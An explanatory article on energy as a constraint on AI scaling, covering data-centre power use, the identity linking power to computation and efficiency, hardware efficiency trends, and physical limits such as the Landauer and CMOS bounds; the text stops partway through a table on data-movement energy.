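# Energy efficiency and the energy constraint on AI scaling

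## What an energy constraint on AI is

An energy constraint on artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on how much computing AI developers can do, set by the price, supply or disposal of energy. AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies install thousands of these in data centres, buildings that power, connect and cool the chips. Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, held 200,000 chips in March 2025 and required about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

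Chip designers keep getting more arithmetic out of each unit of electricity, but AI companies have increased the amount of arithmetic they do even faster, so their demand for power has roughly doubled each year. People use "the energy constraint" for at least three different problems, and a large gain in efficiency would not affect them all in the same way.

### Energy, power and computation

The joule is the standard unit of energy. The watt measures power, the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A joule is a small amount of energy, since even a 10-watt light bulb uses ten every second. The watt-hour is also a unit of energy, equal to what a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million, a gigawatt (GW) a billion and a terawatt a trillion.

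Energy and power are easy to confuse, and the two measures can give quite different impressions of data centres' electricity use. The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts that the world's data centres will consume 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026 and that their power demand will reach 132 GW. But 565 TWh over the 8,760 hours of a year is an average of only about 64 GW. The 132 GW figure probably represents something close to peak demand or installed capacity, which data centres do not use around the clock.

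Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. During training, a model learns patterns from a large body of data. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, that training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, and a typical chatbot reply takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. One training run therefore takes as much computation as about a trillion replies.

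It is unclear whether training or inference uses more energy overall. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) concludes that inference probably uses more, partly because training xAI's Grok 4 took only about 0.2% of the electricity that AI used in 2025. But that figure covers only one final training run, and Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times as much computation for experiments and abandoned models. OpenAI and Google have in the past reported using similar amounts of power for training and inference, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the US non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI.

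Energy efficiency links the two sets of units. For hardware, it is the number of FLOP per joule, which is the same as FLOP per second per watt. Colossus had a theoretical peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and a total site power of 300 MW, so its efficiency was at most about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Such figures depend on the number format. Pilz and colleagues count 16-bit operations, and EPRI notes that switching to less precise 8-bit numbers could in theory double the efficiency of the same chips.

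Not all the electricity that enters a data centre reaches the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power that goes to its computing equipment, so a site with no overhead would score 1. Large AI data centres typically have a PUE under 1.3. Google reports an average of 1.1, so it could save at most about 9% of its power by eliminating the remaining overhead. But PUE counts server fans, network switches and auxiliary processors as computing equipment, along with AI chips. EPRI gives the example of Nvidia's H100, a chip rated at 700 watts. The total is 1,275 watts per chip in a common eight-chip server and about 1,500 in a large cluster. A data centre with an excellent PUE may therefore deliver less than half of its power to the AI chips.

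Average cost is total cost, including upfront spending, divided by the number of units produced. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. For AI, average cost is much higher than marginal cost because the chips, the building and the training must be paid for before the first reply. Energy use can also be measured in both ways. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a reply from a free chatbot is an average, because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Our World in Data puts the marginal energy use of a typical ChatGPT query at about 0.3 watt-hours. The two estimates probably differ in other ways too, so the gap between them doesn't measure training's share. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.3 watt-hours costs 0.003 cents.

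### How much power AI uses

By mid-2026 AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Ostrovsky compares to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated about 30 GW by multiplying the number of AI chips that the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. This overstates actual consumption because it assumes that all the chips run at full power at the same time.

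The other way is to add up electricity use. The usual source is the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres in 2025 at 485 TWh. Our World in Data calculates that this was 1.5% of the electricity generated worldwide. The share is nearer 1.7% of world electricity consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. Data centres that specialise in AI used 155 TWh, or about 0.5% of generation.

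A steady 18 GW, well below 30 GW, would produce 155 TWh in a year. The two power figures differ because chips rarely draw their full rating and the stock of chips was much larger in December 2025 than in January. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also notes that chips may take some time after delivery to come online. Given these differences, the estimates agree about as well as anyone could expect.

### The bill, the connection and the heat

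Some people who say that energy limits AI mean the electricity bill, which is the number of kilowatt-hours used times the price of each. The bill limits AI only as any cost does, because a higher price makes some computation no longer worth doing. Energy costs are small next to hardware costs, and Ostrovsky argues that operators willing to pay for the chips will probably be able to pay for the power.

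Others mean power capacity, the number of megawatts a site can get by a certain date. Spending more does not raise this number quickly. A data centre needs a grid connection or its own power plant. If the connection can deliver 100 MW, chips that would take the site past that limit sit idle, however cheap the electricity is. Power is then the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage currently limits output, so adding more of any other input does not increase output.

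Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they can still run short of it because their demand is concentrated in a few places. They take more than a fifth of the electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data. In Memphis, xAI's training cluster drew the equivalent of 5% of the local utility's peak demand. Capacity also has to cover peak demand rather than average demand, and the IEA reports that the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Developers who build their own gas plants because grid connections are slow have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre requires for a reliable supply.

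Heat is the least discussed of the three. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a data centre drawing 100 MW produces nearly 100 MW of heat. For this reason, engineers use a chip's thermal design power, which is strictly the amount of heat its cooling system must handle, as a stand-in for the most electricity the chip can draw for long periods.

Heat from AI chips is hard to remove because it is concentrated in a small space. Operators pack chips closely because doing so is cheap and efficient. The IEA finds that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects another fourfold increase by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator must get rid of as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers produce. Modern sites pump liquid coolant through metal plates next to the chips, transfer the heat to a separate stream of water and release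 it outdoors. Operators can ease the problem by spreading the chips out or building more cooling, but cooling also uses power, which is one reason PUE stays above 1.

### The accounting identity

A short formula connects power to computation:

**computation per second = facility power ÷ PUE × hardware efficiency × utilisation**

Facility power is the power a site draws, in watts, with its equipment at full load. Dividing it by PUE gives the power available to computing equipment, which Epoch AI (2026) lists as "IT power" in its data on individual sites. Multiplying that by hardware efficiency, in FLOP per joule, gives the theoretical peak in FLOP per second. The efficiency figure must cover all the computing equipment, not just the AI chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the chips achieve. It is usually 30% to 40% for large training runs, according to EPRI, and delays in moving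 data from memory or between chips can lower it. Electricity use does not fall in proportion to utilisation. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70% of their rated power on average.

A hypothetical company with a 100 MW site and a PUE of 1.25 has 80 MW for its computing equipment. If the hardware performs 10¹² FLOP per joule, its peak is 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and at 40% utilisation it delivers 3.2 × 10¹⁹. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 36 days and consume 87 gigawatt-hours if the site ran at full load throughout.

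Now let the company grow. PUE cannot fall below 1 and utilisation cannot rise above 100%, so neither can improve for long. If both stay where they are, they drop out of the comparison between one year and the next:

**growth in power = growth in computation ÷ growth in hardware efficiency**

Suppose the company wants three times as much computation every year and its hardware becomes 1.5 times as efficient every year. Its power needs then double each year (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2), rising from 100 MW to 200 MW after one year. After five years, it performs 243 times as much computation on hardware 7.6 times as efficient, and it needs 3,200 MW. To stay at 100 MW, its hardware efficiency would also have to triple every year.

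Real data fit the formula fairly well. The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency 1.34-fold, which implies that power grew 1.87-fold. Pilz and colleagues found that it grew 2.0-fold, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2. This agreement would be stronger evidence if efficiency had been measured independently, but they calculated it from the same performance and power figures. They also estimated power from the chips at sites whose owners had not reported it.

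A company can also reduce the power needed for a single training run by taking longer over it. The total computation in a run is computation per second times duration, so doubling the duration halves the power needed, though the run uses about the same energy. To estimate power growth, EPRI therefore divides the growth of training computation by the growth of duration and the growth of efficiency. In its example, computation grows fourfold a year, duration 1.26-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold, so power grows about 2.27-fold a year.

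The formula holds by definition, so it doesn't explain or predict what companies will do. EPRI warns that its terms may not be independent, since a breakthrough in efficiency could lead to faster growth in computation instead of slower growth in power. That is especially likely where power is the binding constraint. If the invented company can get no more than 100 MW but still has money for chips, hardware that is 1.5 times as efficient lets it do 1.5 times the computation while still using all 100 MW.

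The formula also counts arithmetic rather than useful work. Better software can answer the same question with fewer FLOP, so tasks per watt-hour is a better measure for AI services. The IEA reports that energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but that newer kinds of task can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply.

### Free electricity and near-zero-energy computing

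The marginal energy cost of computation is the price of electricity times the energy needed for one more operation. It approaches zero if electricity becomes almost free or if each operation comes to need almost no energy. Either change would have much the same financial effect, but only the second would reduce the energy each operation uses.

At an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for the 36-day training run above costs about $8.7 million. If the electricity were free, the company would save that money, but its site would still draw 100 MW, deliver 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and have 100 MW of heat to remove. Price does not appear in the accounting identity, so a change in price alone cannot change the amount of computation that a given connection supports.

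Suppose instead that the price stays the same and the hardware becomes a thousand times as efficient. The bill for the run falls to $8,700. The company could still do the run in 36 days, using 0.1 MW, about what 80 American households use, and producing a thousandth of the heat. Or it could keep using 100 MW and finish in under an hour, if it had enough chips and could feed them data fast enough.

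This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because the effect of free electricity depends on why it is free. If the reason were a generator that anyone could build cheaply and install next to a data centre within weeks, capacity would grow too, but because of the new generators rather than the lower price. If the price fell for another reason, such as a subsidy or a surplus in a distant region, the site's grid connection would stay the same. The data centre would still produce heat in either case.

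Near-zero-energy computing would have limited benefit unless the savings reached the whole system, because AI chips receive less than half of a data centre's power. If the chips needed no power and everything else stayed the same, the site would get less than twice the computation from each watt. In practice, the chips would also need less cooling, so the gain would be somewhat larger, but a thousandfold improvement would require comparable savings in memory, networking and the rest of the server. Even after a thousandfold improvement, power demand would return to its original level in ten years if it kept doubling every year.

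## Measured trends in hardware efficiency

### Koomey's law and the end of Dennard scaling

The longest record of computing efficiency begins in 1946, with vacuum-tube machines. In 2011 the American energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every year and a half since then, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. Koomey later found that this pace held only until about 2000 and that efficiency at full load has since doubled about every 2.7 years, which reduces the gain over a decade from about 100-fold to about 13-fold.

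Much of the slowdown comes from the end of Dennard scaling, a rule for shrinking transistors that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. If a chip maker shrinks every dimension by a factor of k and lowers the voltage by the same factor, capacitance falls by k and the square of the voltage by k², so the energy per switch falls by k³. The smaller transistors also switch k times as fast, and k² times as many fit on each square millimetre. A chip of the same size therefore does k³ times as much work with the same power (k² × k ÷ k³ = 1), and gets no hotter. Chip makers typically aimed for a k of about 1.4, which made each generation about 2.7 times as efficient.

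Dennard scaling, in which voltage falls as transistors shrink, stopped working in the mid-2000s because chip makers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to turn on, and if designers set that threshold too low, current leaks through the transistor even when it is off. Shrinking still reduces capacitance, but that alone makes each generation only about 1.4 times as efficient as the last. With a new generation every two years, efficiency would double every four years. Actual progress was faster because designers found other savings, such as using several slower processor cores instead of one fast one.

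Dennard scaling can't explain all of Koomey's law, since about half of the steady period came before 1974. The early gains came from replacing vacuum tubes with transistors and then putting many transistors on one chip.

### AI chips up to 2026

The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved somewhat faster than that of general-purpose computers has since 2000. Epoch AI estimated in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the efficiency of leading chips grows by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. The most efficient chip in that comparison was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for Nvidia's H100. MTIA is a small chip with less than a fifth of the H100's speed, so the most efficient chip is not necessarily the most powerful.

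A year earlier, Epoch AI researchers had estimated that efficiency doubled every three years, growing about 26% a year. The choice of chips probably explains part of the difference, because efficiency can grow faster among the most efficient chips than among all chips. Epoch AI now tracks more than 180 chips and takes their performance from manufacturers' datasheets, so these are trends in rated efficiency, not efficiency measured in use.

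The number format matters at least as much. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is rated at 300 watts, and its H100, from 2022, at 700 watts. According to Epoch AI's table of chip speeds, the H100 is about four times as fast in 32-bit arithmetic and eight times as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Efficiency therefore rose by 12% a year between the two chips in the 32-bit format and by 27% a year in the 16-bit format.

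Measured in 16-bit operations, Nvidia's main AI chips from 2024 and 2025 have fallen well behind the trend of 40% efficiency growth a year. The GB200 version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at 1,200 watts, or 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Its successor, Blackwell Ultra, has the same 16-bit speed but can draw up to 1,400 watts, so its 16-bit efficiency is about a seventh lower. Nvidia designed it for faster 4-bit arithmetic instead. Growth of 40% a year from the H100's efficiency would have reached about 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule by August 2025, when Blackwell Ultra came out. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, however, still included the 40% figure in 2026.

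FLOP per joule is also becoming a poorer guide to useful output. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can multiply. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20 matches the H100 on some inference work with only a seventh of the raw computing power. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that the company's Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a Blackwell Ultra system. The test used agentic coding, in which a model works through many steps and keeps rereading a growing record of what it has done.

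That is a vendor's best case on one kind of work and does not show a 30-fold gain in the efficiency of arithmetic. A broader measure supports the direction of the claim. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and faster links between chips would account for the further gain of about 1.8 times, though the total includes many older chips.

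### Where the gains came from

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated at a workshop that the efficiency of AI hardware rose 1,250-fold between 2012 and 2024. That is 81% a year, whereas growth of 40% a year would have produced a 57-fold gain. Dally's figure is much higher mainly because it includes the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025).

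Shorter numbers save energy in two ways. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two four-digit numbers takes only 16. Binary circuits work in much the same way, so halving the length of the numbers can cut the energy of a multiplication by up to three-quarters. It also halves the data the chip has to move.

But designers can halve the number of bits only a few times. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit, which can distinguish only two values. Training has more halvings left than inference. It moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and was moving towards 8-bit in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. Dally said that reducing precision is harder in training, whereas Nvidia's chips can do it in inference without losing accuracy.

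Dedicated matrix units also saved a lot of energy. A processor spends energy fetching and decoding every instruction, however little arithmetic the instruction performs. A matrix unit performs a whole block of multiplications and additions per instruction, so each operation carries much less of that overhead. In 16-bit arithmetic, the V100 is about four times as fast with its matrix units as without them, and the H100 more than seven times. Dally put the remaining overhead at under 10%, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by only about 11%. He described number formats and complex instructions as "largely mined out".

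Smaller transistors are the most repeatable source of efficiency gains, but each new generation now brings a modest improvement, and physics limits the total. Dally said the gains of the past decade did not come from smaller transistors, while Epoch AI attributes a 36% annual increase in chip speed to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and specialised design. The two claims mostly concern different gains, because Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed 16-bit format and so leaves out most of the gain that Dally attributes to shorter number formats.

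Designers can also save energy by moving less data or moving it shorter distances. Vivienne Sze of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the same workshop that moving data uses much more energy than computing. Dally said most of the energy goes to computation, but he was discussing communication between chips in a cluster. Sze's claim also covers traffic between a chip and its memory.

Engineers can reuse each piece of data for several operations, stack memory on top of processors, or replace copper wires with optical links. They can repeat some of these steps because the distances data travels can keep shrinking for a while, but Sze warned of problems with cost, manufacturing and cooling. Ayar Labs, which develops optical links, reported that energy efficiency improved 20-fold in experiments with optically connected GPUs. Its representative, Miloš Popović, estimated in late 2024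 that the manufacturing industry needed two or three more years before such links could have a large effect.

Dally expects the next large gains to come from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications where one of the numbers is zero. The savings depend on how many of a model's values can be set to zero without reducing its accuracy, and he said building efficient hardware for sparsity needs more research.

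### Efficiency at the scale of a supercomputer

Pilz and colleagues measured the trend for whole AI supercomputers. They collected public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to March 2025, including only those on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

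The study's rounded growth rates fit the accounting identity fairly well, and the unrounded rates fit it better. The unrounded rates imply that power grew 1.90-fold a year (2.54 ÷ 1.34), against an estimate of 1.95. The implied figure is 2.06 for 8-bit arithmetic, against an estimate of 2.12, and 2.12 for company-owned systems, against 2.16. Each implied figure is 2% to 3% below the estimate. The identity holds exactly for any single system, so the gap probably arises because the researchers fitted separate trends to slightly different sets of systems. For example, they had no power figure for China's Sunway OceanLight.

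In the same data, most of the growth in power came from using more chips. The number of chips in a leading system grew 1.6-fold a year. The speed of each chip also grew 1.6-fold a year, but efficiency grew only 1.34-fold, so each chip needed about 1.19 times as much power as the year before.

Most of the power figures behind these trends are estimates, because owners reported power for only 15% of the systems. For the rest, the researchers multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to cover other computing equipment and then by an estimated PUE. The trend for supercomputers therefore largely reflects the trend in chip datasheets. Reported and estimated power had a correlation of 0.97, but a high correlation is easy to get when the systems' power ranges from a few megawatts to hundreds of megawatts.

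Conventional supercomputers improved at nearly the same rate, which is stronger evidence for the result. The most efficient machines on the Top500 list became 31% more efficient each year from 2013 to 2023. Their owners ran a standard benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic, so lower precision could not have contributed to the gain.

| Hardware | Number format | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
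|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers | Various | 1946–2000 | 59% | 1.5 years | Koomey |
| General-purpose computers | Various | After 2000 | 29% | 2.7 years | Koomey |
| Most efficient Top500 systems | 64-bit | 2013–2023 | 31% | 2.6 years | Pilz and colleagues |
| Leading AI chips | 16-bit | To 2024 | 40% | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 years | Pilz and colleagues |
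| Leading AI supercomputers | 8-bit | 2021–2025 | 26% | 3.0 years | Pilz and colleagues |
| Leading AI supercomputers | Fastest available | 2019–2025 | 51% | 1.7 years | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI chips, inference | 32-bit falling to 4-bit | 2012–2024 | 81% | 1.2 years | National Academies |

For a fixed number format, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 25% to 40% a year, similar to the rate for other computers since 2000. The much higher rates in the table include savings from using number formats with fewer bits, and designers have already made most of those savings for inference.

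### Power that never reaches the chips

GPUs draw only about 41% of the power in a leading AI data centre at peak load. Epoch AI calculated this from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For every watt that the GPUs use, their servers need 1.53 watts in total. Switches and other computing equipment raise this by a factor of 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by a further 1.4, for a total of 2.44 watts. At a 100 MW site, the GPUs would get 41 MW, the rest of the servers 22 MW, other computing equipment 9 MW, and cooling and the building's other needs 29 MW. (These add up to 101 because of rounding.)

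The multiplier for computing equipment here is 1.74 (1.53 × 1.14). Pilz and colleagues used 2.03, which they took from H100 servers and applied to every system. If both figures are accurate, newer servers are about 16% more efficient, a gain the supercomputer study could not detect.

The factor of 1.4 is much higher than the PUE figures that operators publish because Epoch AI used the value at maximum load, while published figures are normally averages over a year. Pilz and colleagues assume that the average for AI data centres fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, which improved efficiency by less than 2% a year and left little room for further reductions. Peak PUE has more room to fall, and it matters more where power is scarce because a site must have enough capacity for its peak demand. Cutting peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 would let a site run 27% more computing equipment on the same connection.

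This distinction probably also explains why Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, says GPUs use 50% to 60% of the energy in the largest companies' data centres. Lowering the PUE in Epoch AI's calculation from 1.4 to 1.1 raises the GPU share from 41% to 52%.

In Nvidia's example of a 100 MW site, 20 MW goes to facility overhead and 10 MW is lost in the racks. Of the 70 MW that reaches the chips, another 10 MW is unavailable for AI work because of failures, restarts and checkpointing (regularly saving a training run's progress), which leaves 60 MW.

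The chips in a large training run work in step, so a fault in one can hold up thousands of others. Meta had 419 component failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, or one every three hours, according to the Uptime Institute. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 200,000 would have one every 15 minutes. GPUs also sit idle while waiting for data from the network, and sometimes between jobs.

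Operators also waste capacity when they reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at once. Nvidia sells software that shifts unused power between racks. In its own inference tests, the company cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts without reducing throughput, which would allow 39% more racks on the same supply. That gain is about as large as a year of progress in chips, but an operator can make it only once.

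### What a fitted trend can predict

Small differences in annual efficiency growth lead to large differences in projected power over several years. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate performance and power directly to June 2030 and get a leading supercomputer that performs 2 × 10²² FLOP per second and needs 9 GW. If efficiency instead grew by a factor of 1.34 a year from the level of Colossus, a machine with the same performance would need about 6.5 GW. The 90% confidence interval for efficiency growth, 1.25 to 1.43, gives a range from 9.4 GW down to 4.6 GW. This range assumes that the trend continues and that the performance forecast is exactly right.

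Even so, every rate in the table falls short of the efficiency growth needed to hold the leading systems' power constant, which is about 2.5-fold a year. The fastest, 1.81-fold a year, depended on shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4. Nothing in the record suggests that ordinary progress in chips will stop the growth in power unless the growth in computation slows sharply.

Hardware improves in jumps when a new generation of chips arrives, so trends are less useful for predicting a particular year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance buyers got per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to account for most spending. Pilz and colleagues found similar jumps in energy efficiency.

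A line fitted to past data doesn't show when the trend will end. By 2000, energy efficiency had doubled every year and a half for more than 50 years. An analyst who extended that trend to 2025 would have predicted a further gain of about 100,000-fold, but at the actual rate of one doubling every 2.7 years, the gain was closer to 600-fold. To predict the slowdown, the analyst would have needed to know why chip makers were about to stop lowering the voltage.

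## Theoretical limits on energy per operation

Physical limits give some indication of how long hardware efficiency can keep improving. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information with any technology, but today's chips use millions of times more than that. CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of these chips, has a much higher minimum, which AI hardware could approach within a few decades.

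### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases a bit, meaning that it sets the bit to a known value regardless of the old one. The least possible heat is the Landauer limit:

**heat per erased bit = kT ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

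*The physics of forgetting* gives the simplest derivation, which uses a box containing a single gas molecule. A partition divides the box in half, and the bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. To reset the bit to 0 without checking its value, an operator removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. A one-molecule gas in a volume V has a pressure of kT/V. Integrating this pressure over the compression from the full volume to half gives kT ln 2 of work. The gas ends at its original temperature, and therefore with its original energy, so all the work has left the box as heat.

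*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (Frank, 2019) argues that better device design cannot lower the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. At the microscopic level, two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. So if a computer turns both 0 and 1 into 0, the difference between them passes into the random motion of the surrounding atoms. This raises their entropy by k ln 2, which at temperature T means heat of kT ln 2. According to Frank, a random bit with no connection to any other data can pass into the surroundings and back without permanently increasing entropy. But processors mostly erase bits that they computed from other bits, and erasing those always increases it. The only way to prevent this is to avoid erasing information, which is the idea behind reversible computing.

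The Landauer limit assumes that erasure can take unlimited time. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) gives a version of the limit for erasure in a fixed time, which adds a term inversely proportional to the duration. Halving the duration therefore doubles the extra heat.

Ordinary electronics may be unable to reach the Landauer limit at any speed. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025, *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*) built a silicon memory cell in which they could count single electrons, and erased it about 2,000 times at room temperature. They erased it slowly enough that speed did not affect the heat released, but the heat still exceeded the limit, and the excess grew as they made the erasure more reliable. The cell stores its bit as charge on a capacitor, which has only one resting state at a given voltage. A stored bit is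 therefore always out of equilibrium, and the cell loses energy as it relaxes. Shimizu and colleagues think the same is probably true of most circuits made from transistors and capacitors.

Comparing the limit with a real chip requires knowing how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits. For 16-bit numbers that is 16 to 64 bits, and the limit for erasing 64 bits is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, or roughly 4 million to 15 million times the minimum.

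### Why reliable switching needs more

Most of that gap will never close, partly because a bit that used only kT ln 2 of energy would be useless. Atoms in a chip are always jostling, and they occasionally deliver enough energy to flip a switch by accident. The probability that thermal noise overcomes an energy barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of kT ln 2, this gives exactly one half, so the switch's state would be random.

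Keeping the error probability down to one in R requires an energy barrier of about kT ln R. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If every transistor has one chance to fail per cycle, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances each second. A barrier of 40 kT would allow about 600 errors a second, and one of 60 kT would allow about one error every nine days. These barriers are about 60 and 90 times the Landauer limit. Frank, a computer scientist who worked on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, similarly told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the interview *Mike Frank on reversible computing* that any reliable irreversible device has to dissipate at least about 40 kT per bit operation at room temperature.

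Noise determines how much energy a signal must have, but only an irreversible circuit has to turn that energy into heat. Ordinary CMOS does so because it charges each part of the circuit abruptly from the power supply and then drains the charge to ground.

### A model of the CMOS limit

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient ordinary CMOS could become. Their model covers digital chips that dissipate their signal energy and keep memory separate from logic, and it adds up two costs:

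**energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

The first bracket is the energy used to switch transistors, and the second is the energy used to charge the wires between them. Charging a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V dissipates ½CV², and discharging it dissipates the same amount, so a full cycle dissipates CV².

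Ho and colleagues assumed 4-bit arithmetic because they wanted an upper limit on efficiency, and gave each quantity a range:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | Published estimates of the thermal-noise limit |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier, up to one with tenfold overhead |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
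| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the spacing of transistor gates |
| Wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 | One per switch |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | Laboratory results, up to an industry forecast |

The switch count starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 370 transistors. Ho and colleagues rounded this down to 300 and assumed that a tenth of them switch in any one operation, which gives 30 switches per operation. The H100, a real chip, has 148,000 transistors for each of its 16-bit operations. Even if only a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times what the multiplication should need.

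They left out leakage through switched-off transistors. In some older transistor designs, leakage of 10 nanoamperes per transistor would consume about 520 watts in a chip the size of the H100. In the fin-shaped transistors that chip makers adopted in the 2010s, leakage would consume about a hundredth of a watt.

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges using the Monte Carlo method, drawing a random value for every quantity, calculating the result and repeating this many times. They drew values on a logarithmic scale, so a switch count between 30 and 300 was as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. The results centred on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

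A rough check supports the arithmetic. The middle of each range gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for transistors and about the same for wires, which together imply 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The simulation gives about half as many because in most draws one of the two energies is much larger than the other and makes up most of the sum.

### The factor of 200

Ho and colleagues had to convert their 4-bit result to compare it with the H100, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplication needs 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. This lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which is 207 times the efficiency of the H100. Allowing for the spread of results, they put the room for improvement at 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

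The conversion is probably pessimistic. The energy needed to move a number or add two numbers is proportional to their length, not its square. If all energy use scaled this way, the efficiency limit for 16-bit operations would be four times higher, or about 800 times the H100's efficiency.

If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for leading chips, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years, or until 2039 counting from 2023. Gains at the ends of the range, 50-fold and 1,000-fold, would take about 12 and 21 years. At 26% a year, Epoch AI's earlier estimate, a 207-fold gain would take 23 years.

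Newer chips have achieved little of this potential improvement. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's GB200 is about 1.5 times as efficient as the H100, which leaves a further improvement of about 140-fold possible. A comparison in 4-bit arithmetic would show more progress.

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Ho and colleagues also collected estimates of the energy that various operations use in current chips. The table below shows these estimates scaled up to one 16-bit number. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and DRAM is the main memory outside the processor.

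| Operation | Energy | Multiple of one arithmetic operation |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 fJ | 1 |
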